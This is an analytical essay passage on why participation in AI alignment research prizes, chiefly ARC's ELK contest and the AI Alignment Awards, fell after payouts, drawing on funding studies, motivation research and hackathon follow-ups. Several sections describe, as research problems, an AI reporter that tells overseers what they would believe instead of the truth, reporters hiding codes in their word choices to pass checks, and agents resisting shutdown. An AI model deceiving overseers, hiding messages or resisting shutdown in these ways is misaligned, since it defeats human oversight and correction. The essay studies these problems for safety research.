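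Winners could also apply for ordinary grants, and a prize may have helped them get one. In April 2019, three months after round four paid out, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, recommended $30,000 for Turner's thesis research on closely related problems. This was three times his total winnings, and the fund recommended it before he had done the work. His case supports the view that prizes alone did not pay for the next year of research, but it also shows that a funder was willing to. He was an unusually strong candidate because he had won two prizes. Nobody appears to have published how many entrants applied for grants or how many were turned down.

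How easily a winner could find a grant depended a good deal on the year. ARC paid the ELK winners in early 2022, just as the FTX Future Fund, a large new funder interested in alignment, was starting up. The fund collapsed that November, and the AI Alignment Awards paid their winners eight months later. Either a shortage of grants or the end of a temporary spike would make ELK posts fall between 2022 and 2023, so the timing doesn't distinguish between them.

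More recent funding calls have been much larger than any of the prizes. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical AI safety research. The call's 21 topics included monitoring a model's internal activations, which is close to what ELK researchers try to do. The UK's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project the same year, with grants of up to £1 million. Granted AI (2026), a website about grants, reported that OpenAI had added £5.6 million, that Microsoft and several philanthropic organizations had joined, and that a second round would open in summer 2026. The first round considered technical proposals alongside others that drew on economics and philosophy, so it would have suited a philosopher like Thornley.

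These calls allow a weak test. If a lack of grants held back work on the prize questions, that work should recover when grants become plentiful. The number of ELK posts on LessWrong has stayed roughly flat since 2024, which suggests little recovery. But projects funded in early 2026 had barely started when the posts were counted, and grant-funded researchers may publish papers that nobody tags on LessWrong. The same count in 2028 would be more informative.

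Prize winners can also receive large grants. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, a $75,000 prize in 2023 for a tournament on existential risk. It had already awarded the institute about $6.3 million in three-year grants, so the prize added roughly 1 percent. The institute did not depend on the prize for its work, so it had no reason to stop after the payout.

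### Research on longer funding and changes of topic

Research on scientists gives some evidence that a longer funding horizon matters. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 life scientists appointed as Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigators in the mid-1990s with scientists who had similar records, had won early-career prizes and relied mainly on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI funds a person for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and allows changes of direction. NIH grants usually pay for a defined project and involve stricter review.

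The HHMI appointment raised scientists' output of papers by 39 percent, and their output of papers in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. They also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than any of their work from before the appointment. The longer, more forgiving funding apparently led them to try riskier things, some of which failed. Funding with roughly this effect would suit open problems in alignment, where a good idea may take a year to show any result.

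The study does not compare grants with prizes, however. Both groups had continuous funding, so neither faced the gap that follows a payout. HHMI also chose its investigators, and the comparison adjusts only for differences that Azoulay and his co-authors could observe. Part of the benefit may come from the amount of money or from HHMI's prestige. The scientists were already established, with laboratories to run, whereas the AI Alignment Awards mainly wanted people who had never worked on alignment. The result therefore supports the call for longer commitments, but it is weak evidence of how many newcomers would stay if they received longer funding.

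*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) examines how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. NIH runs open competitions, where scientists propose their own projects, and targeted calls on subjects it chooses. Myers measured how similar each call's subject was to a scientist's earlier publications and estimated how much expected funding it took to attract scientists whose work was less similar. Getting a scientist to make even a small change of topic took a substantial amount.

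By that standard, $5,000 is very little for a change of field. Entering ELK also took effort. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* predicted that most people who tried it would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. An academic with an established subject might make that effort once for a contest and then return to work that an employer or grantmaker already supports. The finding probably applies less to students, who have no established subject to leave.

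The difficulty of changing research topics explains why few people enter a contest better than it explains why entrants leave. Somebody who has learned the rules of ELK has already done much of the work of switching, and should find a second proposal easier than the first. To explain why entrants leave, one has to assume that they never really changed topics and treated the contest as a brief departure from their usual work.

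### When a payment stops

Psychologists have a more pessimistic theory that paying people for something they enjoy makes them less interested in it once the pay ends. Deci (1971) had 24 students work on puzzles over three sessions and, in the second session only, paid half of them for each puzzle they solved. In each session he left the students alone for eight minutes and timed how long they carried on with the puzzles by choice. The paid group spent 248 seconds on the puzzles in the first session, 314 in the second, when they were paid, and 199 in the third. The unpaid group spent 214, 206 and 242 seconds. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant, as one would expect with so few people.

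Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 experiments on rewards and motivation. Rewards that depended on how well people performed, the type closest to a prize, reduced the time people later chose to spend on the task by 0.28 standard deviations, while positive feedback increased it by 0.33. If this applies to contests, a judge's comments on a losing entry might do more for the entrant's interest than a small award.

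Field studies of longer activities have been more encouraging. In *Incentives to Exercise*, Charness and Gneezy (2009) paid students to go to the gym several times in a month. After the payments stopped, those students still went more often than the comparison group, and the whole increase came from people who had not been regular visitors before. In *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Postreward Task Engagement*, Goswami and Urminsky (2017) found that effort fell straight after a payment ended but then recovered to at least its original level. They attributed the dip mainly to people wanting a break.

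A short dip followed by recovery would look like a real loss of interest to anyone who counted work only in the months after a payout. The gym result also suggests that a temporary payment can start a habit, which is encouraging for contests aimed at newcomers. But going to the gym requires no particular talent, the gym stays open after the payments end, and the puzzles took only minutes. None of these experiments involved a task on which people could work for a year and make no progress.

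All of these studies also paid people fairly reliably for taking part or for doing a task well, whereas most contest entrants receive nothing. ARC gave no money for 141 of the 197 ELK proposals, so when the prizes were paid out, people who had sent only those proposals lost a chance of being paid rather than an actual payment. It is hard to tell from the outside whether they stopped because that chance was gone or because they had just learned that their idea didn't work.

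## Questions too hard or too open for a contest

Entrants whose ideas have failed may stop because they have nothing else to try. If this is right, they made what progress they could in a few weeks and then saw no obvious next step. Steadier funding would have helped only those who already knew how to use the extra time.

ELK is the easiest case to examine, because ARC published its reasons for thinking that each main type of proposal would fail.

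### How ARC tested ELK proposals

ARC's December 2021 report explains the problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, which ARC calls the predictor, forecasts the camera footage. ARC wants to add a reporter, which would read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into terms that people understand. The human simulator answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers match whenever the person is right, but differ when someone has tampered with the camera so well that a viewer would notice nothing, which is the case ARC cares about. If the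 labellers make a mistake, training favors the human simulator, because it would give the same wrong answer.

ARC treats its research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a possible world in which that method would produce the human simulator or another misleading reporter. The builder then changes the method, and they continue until the breaker runs out of counterexamples.

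A counterexample doesn't have to be likely. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a scenario in which an army of tiny machines has replaced everything in the room with fakes. If somebody broke an egg to check, the machines would make the cracking sound and produce a yolk. ARC claimed only that such failures were possible, and left it to the builder to show that they weren't.

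The contest rules listed nine features of a hard case, and entrants had to propose a method that handled all of them at once or show that some were impossible. For example, honest translation might be arbitrarily complicated, and tampering might be impossible to detect by any action taken afterward.

### One proposal and its counterexample

Sam Marks won the contest's largest prize, $20,000, in the first round. The Alignment Research Center lists only him under the strategy of requiring the reporter to be continuous, so he presumably won it for that idea.

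Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond in its place. On the first attempt the screen takes a second to go up, and anyone watching sees it. Each later attempt takes half as long as the one before, so the ninth takes about four thousandths of a second and the tenth about two thousandths. Suppose the tenth is the first that fits between two frames of the video, so a viewer sees nothing wrong.

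The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, and the direct translator's answer is that the diamond is gone both times. The human simulator's answer is that it is gone in the first nine robberies and safe in the tenth. The proposal is to penalize the reporter during training when its answer changes a lot although the world has changed only a little.

The trainer therefore needs a measure of how much the world has changed. The simplest is the distance between the predictor's internal states, the numbers it calculates on the way to its prediction. When the states z and z′ in two cases are close, the trainer adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the reporter's answers, R(z) and R(z′). The trainer could ask only questions whose answers should vary smoothly, such as where an object is.

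ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its description of the world as sentences. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "the diamond is not on the pedestal" differ by one word, so the two internal states may be very close even though they describe opposite facts. The direct translator answers yes in one case and no in the other, so it incurs a large penalty. The human simulator depends only on the footage. If a screen hides the theft, it answers yes both times and incurs no penalty, so the penalty favors the human simulator it was designed to eliminate.

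An obvious fix is to make the predictor represent the world more smoothly, for example by requiring its internal state to change gradually over time. ARC doubted that such a representation always exists. It also pointed out that the fix can fail for the same reason as the original idea, because a small change in a ball's momentum can put the ball in a very different place a few seconds later. ARC had neither found nor received a definition of continuity that avoided these problems.

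Anyone continuing this line of work after the payout would have had to find that definition, which may be as hard as the problem the entrant started with. ARC's own researchers had already tried to find it.

### The unclaimed $50,000 prizes

Under the contest rules, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would pay $5,000 for any method that it could break only with a new counterexample. To win $50,000, an entry needed an idea that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC would pay amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew, and for entries that supplied a new counterexample or clarified the problem.

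Nobody won a $50,000 prize, although winning one did not require solving ELK. ARC evidently judged that none of the 197 proposals was both new to it and either promising enough or hard enough to break. This standard was difficult for outsiders to meet, because they had about six weeks and ARC had already been working on the problem for months.

Many entrants also reached the same ideas independently. ARC's results list 28 people and teams under six types of proposal, with 16 of them under the same type. ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. This supports the view that people found the accessible ideas quickly and then ran out.

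Some entrants felt the same way about their own work. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had not sat on ARC's board. He wrote that he had reached his goal of understanding the report well enough to nitpick it, but hadn't found any solution he would be excited about as substantive progress on alignment.

### The judges' view of the AI Alignment Awards

The winning entries on goal misgeneralization were mostly early sketches. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for a mathematical treatment of how an AI system comes to pursue a goal that merely correlates with the one its trainers intended. He compared this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them a love of their children. John Wentworth, one of the judges, praised his unusually strong grasp of the issue but wrote that the proposal itself "isn't particularly promising", as Ruthenis recognized.

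Paul de Font-Reaulx won $5,000 for arguing that people's values have a structure an AI system could learn, because people want many things only as a means to other things. Wentworth found the idea interesting and new to him but said the paper had little technical development. Another judge, Richard Ngo, called the third winning entry rough but said its ideas could be promising after further investigation.

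These remarks fit the view that a contest can pay for the first few weeks of work on an idea but not for the months of technical work that might show whether the idea is any good. They don't show that the work was impossible.

The next step for one winning idea depended on a different unsolved problem. Elliot Nelson won $6,000 for proposing that an agent could have a reason to accept being switched off if it expected its overseers to improve its beliefs before restarting it. Ngo commented that the idea would probably require ways to elicit or interpret the hidden beliefs of powerful models, which is close to the problem ARC's entrants had failed to solve a year earlier.

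### Vague and precise questions

Before the AI Alignment Awards closed, a few machine learning researchers criticized the contest's design. One doubted that much would come of the contest, because the problems were so hard and contests might be a poor way to solve hard problems. Another compared it unfavorably with the Inverse Scaling Prize, which had a more precise and partly quantifiable rubric and a more diverse panel.

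The organizers agreed that precise criteria and a more diverse panel were better, all else being equal, but said nobody had yet defined many of the core problems in alignment, including the two in their contest, well enough for precise grading. They saw the contest as a way to make these problems somewhat less vague so that more people would think about them.

Work on a measurable question is easier for others to continue. Anyone could run the winning inverse scaling tasks on a larger model, and researchers did so within about a month of the contest's close. ELK entrants, by contrast, had only ARC's judgment to rely on. ARC admitted its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest and warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value.

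A precise question can still be hard. Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results* describes a 2023 contest on two precise mathematical problems. Roughly, the task was to quickly complete a grid of numbers with most entries missing, so that a certain quantity calculated from the grid could never be negative. Nobody sent a complete solution. ARC gave three partial prizes of $500, one for solving a related problem and pointing to a relevant paper, one for an analysis in a comment, and one for showing that the task reduced to computing a known mathematical quantity.

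ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it was probably not overlooking a simple answer. It had wanted a method whose computation grew with the logarithm of the precision, so that each extra decimal place added a fixed amount. It now guessed that the computation would have to grow as a power of the precision, so that each extra decimal place multiplied it.

ARC had wanted the quantity vᵀBv, which the grid B defines for every list of numbers v, to be non-negative for all v at once. It then expected to require this only for a particular v, when it already had a proof for that v. Eric Neyman had proved a similar limit on a related question. No fast method could have the stronger property along with ARC's other requirements unless two classes of computational problem that most experts believe to be different are the same.

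The matrix contest therefore did no better than the ELK contest at producing solutions, but its failure was easier to interpret. The contest ARC opened in 2026 goes further towards measurable questions by scoring entries numerically.

### Discouragement by strong winners

A question can also seem too hard to newcomers who compare themselves with the winners. The commenter who blamed polished winning entries for the decline of the AI Alignment Prize would probably have stopped too if the prize had been their only reason to work on alignment.

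Another commenter wondered whether people were put off by having to compete with experienced researchers who already had funding. A third thought the organizers should not have expected important new work within about six months. That would require progress on alignment to be fairly easy and fairly many people to be capable of it, and the commenter saw no good reason to believe either.

Nobody seems to have asked people why they stopped entering, though one participant in the discussion suggested surveying the applicants.

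The ELK contest offers a weak comparison. While it was open, the Alignment Research Center announced the first winners' names and awards but withheld its summaries of their proposals until after the deadline. Later entrants knew that people were winning money but couldn't see how good the winning work was, and most of the entries arrived in that period. In the AI Alignment Prize, where anyone could read the winning posts, entries fell. This fits the idea that polished winners discourage newcomers, but the contests also differed in many other ways, including the size of the prizes and the rush before a single deadline.

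### Whether the winners left anything to build on

Difficulty alone cannot explain a loss of interest. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and its difficulty is part of the attraction. They have also been able to make progress without solving it, by proving results that would follow from it and narrowing down where a counterexample could be. The explanation must therefore be that the prize questions produced no partial results for others to build on.

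For ELK this is partly true. Most of the results ARC published after the contest were negative, because proposals won by failing for a new reason. Readers learned several approaches to avoid but did not get a method that worked even in a limited setting. The burst of ELK posts in December 2022 followed a paper with a method that other researchers could run on existing language models, which suggests that people came back once they had a method to try.

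But entrants did build on one another's ideas. David Dalrymple won $5,000 for a proposal he had made before the contest opened. He estimated that he would have been only half as likely to think of it without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the money. He based the share on the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which the people could have joined. If Viteri comes first, he adds nothing, because his comment alone produces no proposal. If Dalrymple comes first, he adds half the prize and Viteri adds the other half. Viteri's average is therefore a quarter. Viteri then won $10,000 in the first round for a full proposal of his own.

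The most popular type of ELK proposal also improved in response to objections. It rewarded the reporter when a second AI system could use its answers, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. ARC's first counterexample was a reporter that hides a code in its choice of words, and proposals that failed this test earned at most an honorable mention. Better proposals restricted the reporter to short answers and checked that the answers were consistent with one another. ARC paid prizes for these proposals, which it could break only by imagining a reporter that hides its code in claims nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

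After the payout, at least one winner argued that nobody had a counterexample to one of their proposals. An ARC researcher agreed that the proposal seemed more promising than the versions that hidden codes could defeat, sketched a possible counterexample, and promised to think about it more.

The shutdown problem is the clearest exception, because Maximilian Snyder's $11,000 entry left a result that anyone can use. He considered two conditions that one might want an agent to satisfy:

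- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected payoff.
- If one action pays more than another when shutdown happens and also pays more when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action. Such an agent won't pay to change its chance of being shut down.

Snyder proved that no agent can satisfy both without cycling. His proof uses four actions, with made-up numbers as an illustration.

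| Action | Chance of shutdown | Payoff if shut down | Payoff if not | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first condition makes the agent prefer A to B and C to D. The second makes it prefer B to C and D to A, because in both cases 1 is greater than 0 and 11 is greater than 10. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A.

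Anyone who proposes a solution to the shutdown problem now has to say which condition it gives up. Nate Soares, who judged the entry, expected it to be useful for this purpose and noted that impossibility results have often revealed ways forward.

In his winning entry, Thornley examined the conditions behind his own theorems one at a time and proposed dropping the assumption that an agent always either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. The agent he proposed would have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, and he suggested a way to train it. Soares called this a great start.

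If interest fades for lack of partial results, work on the shutdown problem should have declined less after 2023 than work on goal misgeneralization, where the winners mostly left ideas for others to develop. Nobody seems to have counted the later work on either problem.

### When stopping is reasonable

If a contest shows that a question is badly posed, researchers should change it, and work on the original version should fall. The matrix problems are a clear example. It is less clear whether ELK was badly posed, although ARC itself later raised a serious doubt about the problem.

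ELK assumes that the predictor knows about the tampering and only has to report it. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a predictor that in some sense doesn't know whether the people on camera are really smiling or someone has tampered with the sensors. Such a predictor could not answer honestly even if it tried, so there would be no knowledge to elicit. ARC called this situation extremely weird and accepted that one might not count it as a failure of ELK.

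Others objected to ARC's demand for a method that works in the worst case. One commenter argued that many internal mechanisms can fit the same training data, so choosing between them requires some assumption about the model's structure, and a method that must work for every model can't rely on one. Another, who had apparently entered the contest, concluded that nobody could elicit knowledge from an arbitrary AI system, though it might be possible for a system built in a known way, and had mostly moved on to other questions. This is one of the few documented cases of someone losing interest in ELK itself, and it happened because they believed the problem as stated had no solution.

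The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not share that belief when it paid the winners. One of its researchers put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at about one in three, and said they would probably keep going until someone showed that their reasons for optimism were wrong or they had worked for a long time without tangible progress. ARC's later work on the presumption of independence took up a different immediate question, but ARC did not give up on the original one.

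Entrants had much less information than ARC when deciding whether to continue. After the first round, one entrant described spending a lot of time on approaches that seemed to lead nowhere, and wasn't sure whether this meant they were unsuited to the field.

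## Entrants working in their spare time

Most entrants may never have had to decide whether to continue. They had jobs or courses, set aside some evenings for a contest, and stopped at the deadline. If they had always planned to stop then, they didn't necessarily lose interest, and the drop afterwards needs no further explanation.

A weaker version is that entrants would have liked to continue, but other commitments left them too little time. The difference matters for reversing the drop, because paid research time might bring back people whose jobs got in the way but would do little for those who had already done what they set out to do.

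### Hours spent on ELK

Holden Karnofsky gave the clearest account of a planned end to an entrant's work. He spent several hours reading ARC's report and several more thinking about counterexamples, often on walks. He spent another two or three rereading passages and writing up rough ideas, on which ARC gave him feedback. After these 10 to 15 hours, he didn't think he was on track to win anything. He expected that even if he failed, he would feel he had seen what was hard about the problem. He wrote that this was the main benefit he wanted.

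Karnofsky then spent another 10 to 15 hours and produced proposals good enough to win a prize. A good amount of the 20 to 30 total hours felt like leisure to him. He has almost no formal technical education, but he had discussed AI safety a lot, including with Paul Christiano, so a typical newcomer would probably have needed longer.

A co-author of ARC's report who didn't work at ARC is a better example of other commitments getting in the way. They spent about 100 hours on the report and had a rough idea for a proposal within 30 minutes of trying, but never developed it because work and life were hectic. They estimated that someone in their position would need about ten hours to read the finished report and ten to work out a proposal, with a 50 percent chance of winning $5,000. That averages $125 an hour, not counting the larger prizes. A co-author may not have been able to collect the money,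 but this one was clearly interested in the problem.

Two engineers described smaller commitments while the contest was open. One, who had worked in software for about 15 years but had never held a machine learning job, had spent eight hours on the report and planned to take a day off work to continue, for a total of around 20 hours. The other, a machine learning engineer, had thought of two approaches in two hours but didn't want to waste ARC's time by submitting them. Other commenters urged this engineer to send them in. Neither engineer's comment shows what they did next.

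An ARC employee proposed a rough test of whether somebody might suit alignment research. A person with a degree in mathematics or computer science and no background in alignment would spend ten hours on the report, ten resolving confusions and ten looking for a proposal. Finding a decent proposal would suggest a pretty good fit. The employee added that failing to find one in those 30 hours doesn't show that somebody is unsuited to the field.

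If each of the 197 proposals took 30 hours, entrants did about 5,900 hours of work, or roughly three years of full-time research for one person, and ARC paid about $46 an hour for it. The real figure could be quite different, because experienced people needed far less time and some entrants sent more than one proposal. Entrants did this work in about six weeks, and nobody could have expected those with jobs to keep up that pace.

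### Who won the AI Alignment Prize

In the 2019 discussion of the AI Alignment Prize, a commenter who worked on the LessWrong site counted 16 awards and could not find a winner with a full-time project outside alignment. As far as they could see, the winners either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to focus fully on the contest. The commenter had not entered because they had a job and expected to need about a month to produce anything that could win.

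If this is right, the people working in their spare time were mostly among the losers, whom outsiders can rarely trace.

Alexander Turner's reply partly contradicts the commenter. He wrote that during round three he was doing research on computational molecule design and finishing his coursework, and that he developed his winning idea in his spare time. The idea, which he called whitelisting, was to let an AI system cause only approved kinds of change to its surroundings. It mainly occupied him on and off for a few months, at perhaps five to ten hours a week. He thought about it on his two daily walks, in the shower and in class when he was bored. He spent about 13 hours on a follow-up post, the first five of them thinking on a flight.

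An employed person could probably have found that many hours too, but Turner had reasons to keep working on the idea after the deadline. He used it in an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, and extended it into the final project for a statistics course. An engineer who spends a day's leave on ELK has much less use for the result once the contest is over.

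Entrants who work in their spare time don't necessarily leave the field. A commenter who seems to have been one of the organizers told Turner that they had got into it in a similar way, by thinking about it for fun.

Other entrants may have had little interest to begin with. In a separate discussion of prizes, one person described a creative writing contest for which they felt they ought at least to "buy a raffle ticket". They spent a few hours on a story, missed the deadline and felt a bit deflated. They worried that large general prizes attract people who enter because they might as well try and who could do more good elsewhere, and they preferred narrower contests that call for specialized skills. If some alignment entrants were like this, their leaving may even have been good. But a short story is much easier to attempt than ELK, so contests that involve reading a long technical report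 probably attract fewer of these people.

### The entry format of the AI Alignment Awards

The organizers of the AI Alignment Awards at first asked for only a 500-word abstract. If many people entered, undergraduate and graduate students would screen the abstracts and pass the better ones to the senior judges. The organizers would then often ask entrants with promising abstracts for something longer.

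The contest was open to anyone, and the announcement encouraged readers to share it with student mailing lists, chat groups and clever friends who liked solving puzzles. The organizers hoped to find promising researchers, make more people aware of the two problems, and make progress on them. Their funder, Open Philanthropy, described the contest as asking participants to share ideas. An entrant who wrote 500 words, heard nothing more and went back to their job had done everything the organizers asked.

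A researcher who had worked for years on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown, was glad of any attempt to bring in more people, because almost nobody was working on the problem. But he found it a bit strange to expect meaningful progress from a 500-word essay that about ten students would judge first. He called it an essay contest and thought the label "research contest" might offend actual researchers.

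The organizers answered that the abstract was meant to save entrants time by letting them get feedback on an idea before spending weeks on proofs or experiments. The researcher said this made the contest look less weird and more useful. He recommended stating clearly on the website that the essay was often only the first step, and that most of the money would go to people who did significant research beyond it, if that was the plan. Some entrants had presumably read the website as he had and concluded that 500 words was the whole task.

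The critics from machine learning were more worried about who would judge the entries. One of them skimmed the four judges' publication records and found only one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference. This critic guessed that more than 60 percent of their lab would react badly and might conclude that people worried about alignment had money but no knowledge of machine learning, or looked down on academic research.

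The organizers' reply did not convince the critic. The organizers said they had picked the judges from the few people who had thought substantially about these problems. One judge was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralization, and another of a foundational paper on corrigibility. Several machine learning researchers had commented on the plans before the launch, and none had called the panel extremely weird. The organizers also said they had not designed the contest to attract established researchers, though they would welcome entries from them.

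This disagreement matters for what happened after the payout. Established researchers have salaries, students and some freedom to choose their next project, so they could most easily have turned a prize entry into a year of work. A contest that attracts students and professionals from other fields reaches more people who are new to the problem, but fewer who can keep working on it. The organizers deliberately chose this approach, and it suits their first two hopes better than the third.

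One participant commented under the AI Alignment Awards results that entering had been worthwhile because the contest forced them to read more about how complex the alignment problem is. This is what the organizers meant by raising awareness, and it would not appear in any count of later papers. Like Thornley, the winner Paul de Font-Reaulx at least intended to continue, writing in his abstract that he hoped to connect his ideas more closely with existing alignment research in future work.

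### A survey of contest participants

Without a survey of alignment entrants, the closest evidence comes from biomedical image analysis contests, where teams write software for tasks such as outlining organs in medical scans. In *Biomedical image analysis competitions*, Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues (2022) sent a survey to participants in all 80 competitions held with two conferences in 2021. They used answers from the first conference to improve the questions and analyzed 249 responses from the second. Among competitions with a known number of participants, the median response rate was 72 percent. They asked participants to respond before learning their final ranking, so that winning or losing would not affect their answers.

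| Reason for taking part | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Exchanging knowledge | 70% |
| Comparing their own method with others | 65% |
| Access to data | 52% |
| Being part of a publication about the contest | 50% |
| Winning | 42% |
| Networking | 31% |
| Awards or prize money | 16% |

Respondents could choose several reasons. Some of the competitions offered no prize money, which lowers the last figure, but money would probably have ranked well below knowledge exchange anyway. Every reason in the table except access to data is largely satisfied once the results come out. If alignment entrants had similar motives, most had either got what they wanted by the payout or learned that they wouldn't.

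Respondents worked longer hours than the entrants in the ELK accounts. The median respondent spent 80 hours developing a method, and the middle half spent between 42 and 200. Even so, 32 percent felt they had not had enough time. Respondents typically decided to submit only two and a half weeks before the deadline, after a median of 60 hours of preparation. Many therefore seem to have treated the contest as an experiment they could abandon.

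Eisenmann and colleagues found, though, that 86 percent of these entrants had academic affiliations and 34 percent were doctoral students, while only 4 percent belonged to no institution. For 54 percent, it was their first machine learning competition. A doctoral student in medical imaging who enters a contest on medical images is working close to their own subject and can probably reuse the code, which an engineer entering an alignment contest usually can't do. So although the motives look similar, the comparison probably understates how many alignment entrants would leave. The survey also can't show how many people kept working on the task, because they answered around the time of the deadline.

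### What happens after a hackathon

Studies of hackathons follow people for longer. A hackathon is a short event at which teams build working software, often for prizes. *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb, 2020) covers 592 projects by 1,912 people at 73 hackathons in spring 2018, many of them at universities. Each project had a public code repository, a shared online folder that records every change. About six months later, the researchers checked when the teams had last changed their code.

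| Time after the hackathon | Projects still active | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any time afterwards | 209 | 35.3% |
| By day 6 | 101 | 17.1% |
| After 5 months | 21 | 3.6% |

The counts are worked out from the published percentages. This is a very steep decline, and it happened without any difficult open problem.

The teams' written plans help test the claim that most people never meant to stay. About 54 percent, or 317 teams, stated concrete plans to continue. Even if all 21 projects still active after five months belonged to those teams, 296 of the 317, or 93 percent, had stopped. Most of these teams had meant to continue, at least when they filled in a public project page that might impress judges or employers. For them, the weaker version of the claim, in which other commitments take over, fits better than the idea that they had planned to stop.

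In general, stating an intention to continue did not predict who was still working months later. The one exception Nolte and colleagues found was among teams that wrote that they intended to find more users, raise money or start a company. With other factors held fixed, these teams stopped at a rate about 42 percent lower than the rest. Like Turner, they had a use for the project beyond the event.

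Winning a prize raised a team's odds of continuing in the first six days but had no detectable effect on whether its project lasted for months. The analysis gave more weight to prizes that fewer teams won. A team that won the only prize among ten had about 5.3 times a non-winner's odds of continuing in those six days, other things equal. The projects that teams updated most often in the first week tended to stop sooner, perhaps because those teams were polishing a finished prototype. In an alignment contest, a burst of posts by winners in the weeks after the payout would therefore be poor evidence of lasting interest.

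The measure misses some work, because a team could move its code elsewhere or use the idea in a new project. Some participants only wanted to try out a new technology. Nolte and colleagues also warn that they can't tell from their data what caused teams to continue. Unlike software, an idea about the shutdown problem doesn't need maintenance, so somebody could return to it after a year without leaving any trace in between.

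A much smaller study in *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) followed five hackathon teams and found the same gap between plans and behavior. About 70 percent of the members meant to continue, but none of them was going to be involved in the projects' next stage. Other groups that already had or were planning similar products took over two of the projects. One participant thought a project needed another month to become really usable. A company can spare a month more easily than someone with a job or exams can.

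Some organizers report much better results. Luminary Labs' *After the challenge* describes a survey of prize recipients from contests the company designed for clients, in which 92 percent of teams had continued developing their solutions and two-thirds had raised funding afterwards. But the company sells contests, it asked only winners, and a team could presumably answer yes after a few more weeks of work. Nolte and colleagues counted everyone and looked at what teams did. These choices probably explain much of the difference between 92 percent and 3.6 percent, though a team that wins a client's contest may also have more reason to continue than students at a hackathon.

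DrivenData, a company that runs machine learning competitions for other organizations, has published Lipstein's *Life beyond the leaderboard*, a review of what happens to winning entries. Lipstein admits that sometimes nothing more happens after the competition, and he describes successes without saying how common they are. In most of these successes, the organization that wanted the answer or DrivenData's own staff did the later work, sometimes with a winner. For example, after a competition on forecasting disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, US government scientists and one of the winners built the top two models into a public forecasting service. After a competition on predicting poverty, the World Bank hired Aiven Solatorio, who had finished fifth among 2,300 participants, and he had worked there for seven years when Lipstein wrote.

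The great majority of those 2,300 people presumably went back to what they had been doing before. Lipstein doesn't treat this as a failure, because the sponsor needed only a few good models and one or two people to carry them forward.

### Entrants with paid research time

Having only spare time to work explains why most entrants leave, but not why people with paid research time would. Winners who already did alignment research for a living, such as Garrabrant, could have made a contest idea their next project. If such winners dropped a prize question, it was because something else looked more promising or because they were stuck, which is to be expected with such hard questions.

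Salaried researchers can also drop promising questions when no prize is involved. The corrigibility researcher who criticized the AI Alignment Awards gave an example from his own field, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this approach, an AI system is uncertain what a person wants and learns by watching them, which gives it a reason to let the person switch it off. That reason weakens as the system learns more. He thought people could fix this in various ways, such as limiting how much the system learns, but knew of very little follow-up by the original researchers or anyone else. He had not searched the literature thoroughly since 2019, so he may have missed some.

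The view also does not easily explain why entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell from about 40 to 10. Even if people planned to enter only once, new people with a few free evenings could have replaced them in each round and kept entries level. The view explains the fall only if the contest had already reached most of the interested people on one forum, which is plausible but nobody has checked.

The organizers may have accepted this turnover, or even wanted it. ARC wanted to find people to hire, and 30 hours of someone's attention could be enough for that. The AI Alignment Awards aimed to get more people thinking about two neglected problems. A short look by many people takes little of each person's time and might turn up an idea that specialists had missed. But the overlap among the ELK proposals suggests that this approach has a limit. Nearly 200 short attempts, totaling three years of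 work, will tend to produce the same early ideas many times, while one person working for three years would have had to get past them.

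## Organizers who move on

Only ARC had read all 197 ELK proposals, so entrants could repeat one another's ideas without knowing it. An organizer also sets the question, answers queries about it, decides what counts as progress, and may want the results for its own research. Perhaps work on a prize question depends on this attention, and drops because the organizer has moved on and nobody is waiting for the next answer.

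The Alignment Research Center (ARC) took on a lot of this work during the ELK contest. It urged entrants to ask questions however "dumb" they seemed, promised to try to answer them all, and offered verdicts on rough outlines, ranging from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify". If ARC's two researchers spent two hours on each proposal, judging alone would have taken both of them about five weeks. When it announced the results, ARC said it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes but didn't have time to correct them.

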